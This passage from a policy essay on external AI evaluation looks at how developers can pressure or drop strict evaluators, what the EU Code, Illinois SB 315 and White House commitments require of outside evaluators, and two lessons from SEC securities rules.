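Every design gives a developer some reason to avoid a strict evaluator. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. In his deliberately silly example, Andy leaves an AI company and sets up an organisation that evaluates it. During the evaluation, the company offers him a job at four times his salary. Andy worries that he will never get the job or be invited back unless his report is glowing, so he writes a favourable one.

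Bak-Coleman is right that editorial control doesn't solve this. Andy could have controlled every word and still chosen flattering ones. A right to dissent also doesn't help an evaluator that is afraid to use it. Bak-Coleman also criticises how the standard treats job offers and past consulting, which matters because people often move between AI companies and the organisations that test them.

The proposals include some partial remedies, but none obliges a developer to invite the same evaluator again. Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before an evaluator's staff can join a company they have assessed, and they want evaluators to disclose personal and financial conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. The Forum's signatories ask for protection from retaliatory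 lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

A developer may also withdraw after seeing the findings. Charnock and colleagues discuss an "exit clause", which would let the developer block the findings but still require disclosure of the assessment's purpose and dates. In the invented case, readers wouldn't learn about the attack, but they would have reason to be suspicious, because they would know that an evaluator had tested the safeguards against hacking in a given month and that the developer had blocked the results.

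This is better than a silent withdrawal, and it might persuade a nervous company to take part. But the clause would appeal most to the companies with the worst results. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that it would let a developer keep adverse findings from the public, and they don't include it in their recommendations.

### What current rules require

The EU, Illinois and the White House have all adopted rules or commitments that involve outside evaluators or auditors, but none appears to give an evaluator a say over a developer's summary.

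The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to protecting evaluators' own words. According to the text quoted by Charnock and colleagues, developers that sign the Code must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. These developers also include any available evaluator reports in the model report they send to the EU's AI Office, on terms that let evaluators control the publication of their findings. Regulators can therefore compare the evaluator's account with the developer's. But the public may see only a shortened version of the developer's report, and the Code doesn't require an evaluator to approve that version. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence, so it concerns who may test a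 model more than who describes the results.

Illinois SB 315 requires large developers to describe, in a published framework, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer could satisfy this requirement by writing that it invites outside tests and summarises them in its system cards. The law's signed annual audit is a stronger protection, but it doesn't cover each evaluator's test of each new model.

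In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has presented its November agreements with four outside assessors as a way of meeting those commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These steps could give companies many more outside findings to summarise, which makes the lack of a rule on summaries more important.

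### Two rules from US securities law

Companies that sell shares to the public are tempted, as AI developers are, to make themselves look better by citing a respected outsider. US securities law deals with this in two ways that resemble recorded consent and the statement of agreement and dissent.

Rule 436 under the Securities Act of 1933 applies to registration statements, the documents companies file when they offer securities to the public. If a company quotes or summarises an expert's report in a registration statement, it must also file the expert's written consent, which must expressly cover the quotation or summary. For example, a mining company needs an engineer's consent to summarise the engineer's estimate of how much gold is in the ground and name the engineer as the source. If AI developers had to follow the same rule, OpenAI would need Apollo's written consent before publishing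 its summary of Apollo's findings.

Investors can sue an expert who consented to be named if the expert's part of the document is materially misleading. This makes experts careful, but it can also lead them to refuse consent. Until 2010, the major credit-rating agencies were exempt from the consent rule. When Congress removed the exemption in the Dodd-Frank Act, the agencies refused to let companies include their ratings in registration statements, to avoid liability. Sales of some bonds backed by loans stalled because other rules required their documents to include information about ratings. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the market, soon allowed companies to leave the ratings out.

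Investors in those bonds got less information in the official document than before. Something similar could easily happen with system cards if consent exposed evaluators to lawsuits. A small nonprofit such as METR might be unable to afford even one lawsuit, so it would have good reason to refuse consent even to an accurate summary. A consent rule for system cards should therefore establish only that the evaluator accepts the description of its work, without making the evaluator liable for the model's safety.

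The other rule, Item 304 of the SEC's Regulation S-K, applies when a public company dismisses its auditor or the auditor resigns. The company must disclose certain facts about the departure, including any serious disagreements over accounting or the audit during roughly the previous two years. It must give the former auditor a copy by the day it files the disclosure, and ask for a letter saying whether the auditor agrees and, if not, where it disagrees. It must then file the letter publicly.

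If the auditor's letter isn't ready, the company can file its own account first and ask the auditor to reply in time for the company to file the letter within ten business days. This timing works particularly well because the auditor's version soon becomes public without delaying the company's announcement. A developer could likewise publish its system card on launch day and add the evaluator's statement within two weeks.

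Item 304 also suggests a way to discourage developers from dropping strict evaluators. If an evaluator had a section in one card but not in the next, the developer could give the reason in a sentence, and the evaluator could say whether it agreed. Readers would then not have to guess why, for example, METR and CAISI have no section in the GPT-6 Astra card.

The comparison with securities law is imperfect in several ways, however. The SEC can punish a company that ignores these rules, whereas a developer that broke a voluntary promise to print an evaluator's statement would mostly risk embarrassment. A public company must also have an auditor, so if it dismisses a strict one, it has to find another willing to sign, while an AI developer can often leave the test out.

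AI evaluators also lack the broad agreement on methods that Cotra argued accountants have. Readers would therefore learn little from a bare "we disagree", and the evaluator would need to give at least one reason.

Finally, a departing auditor has less to lose than an evaluator. The auditor has already lost the client and probably has many others, whereas an evaluator would usually be writing its letter while still hoping to test the developer's next model.
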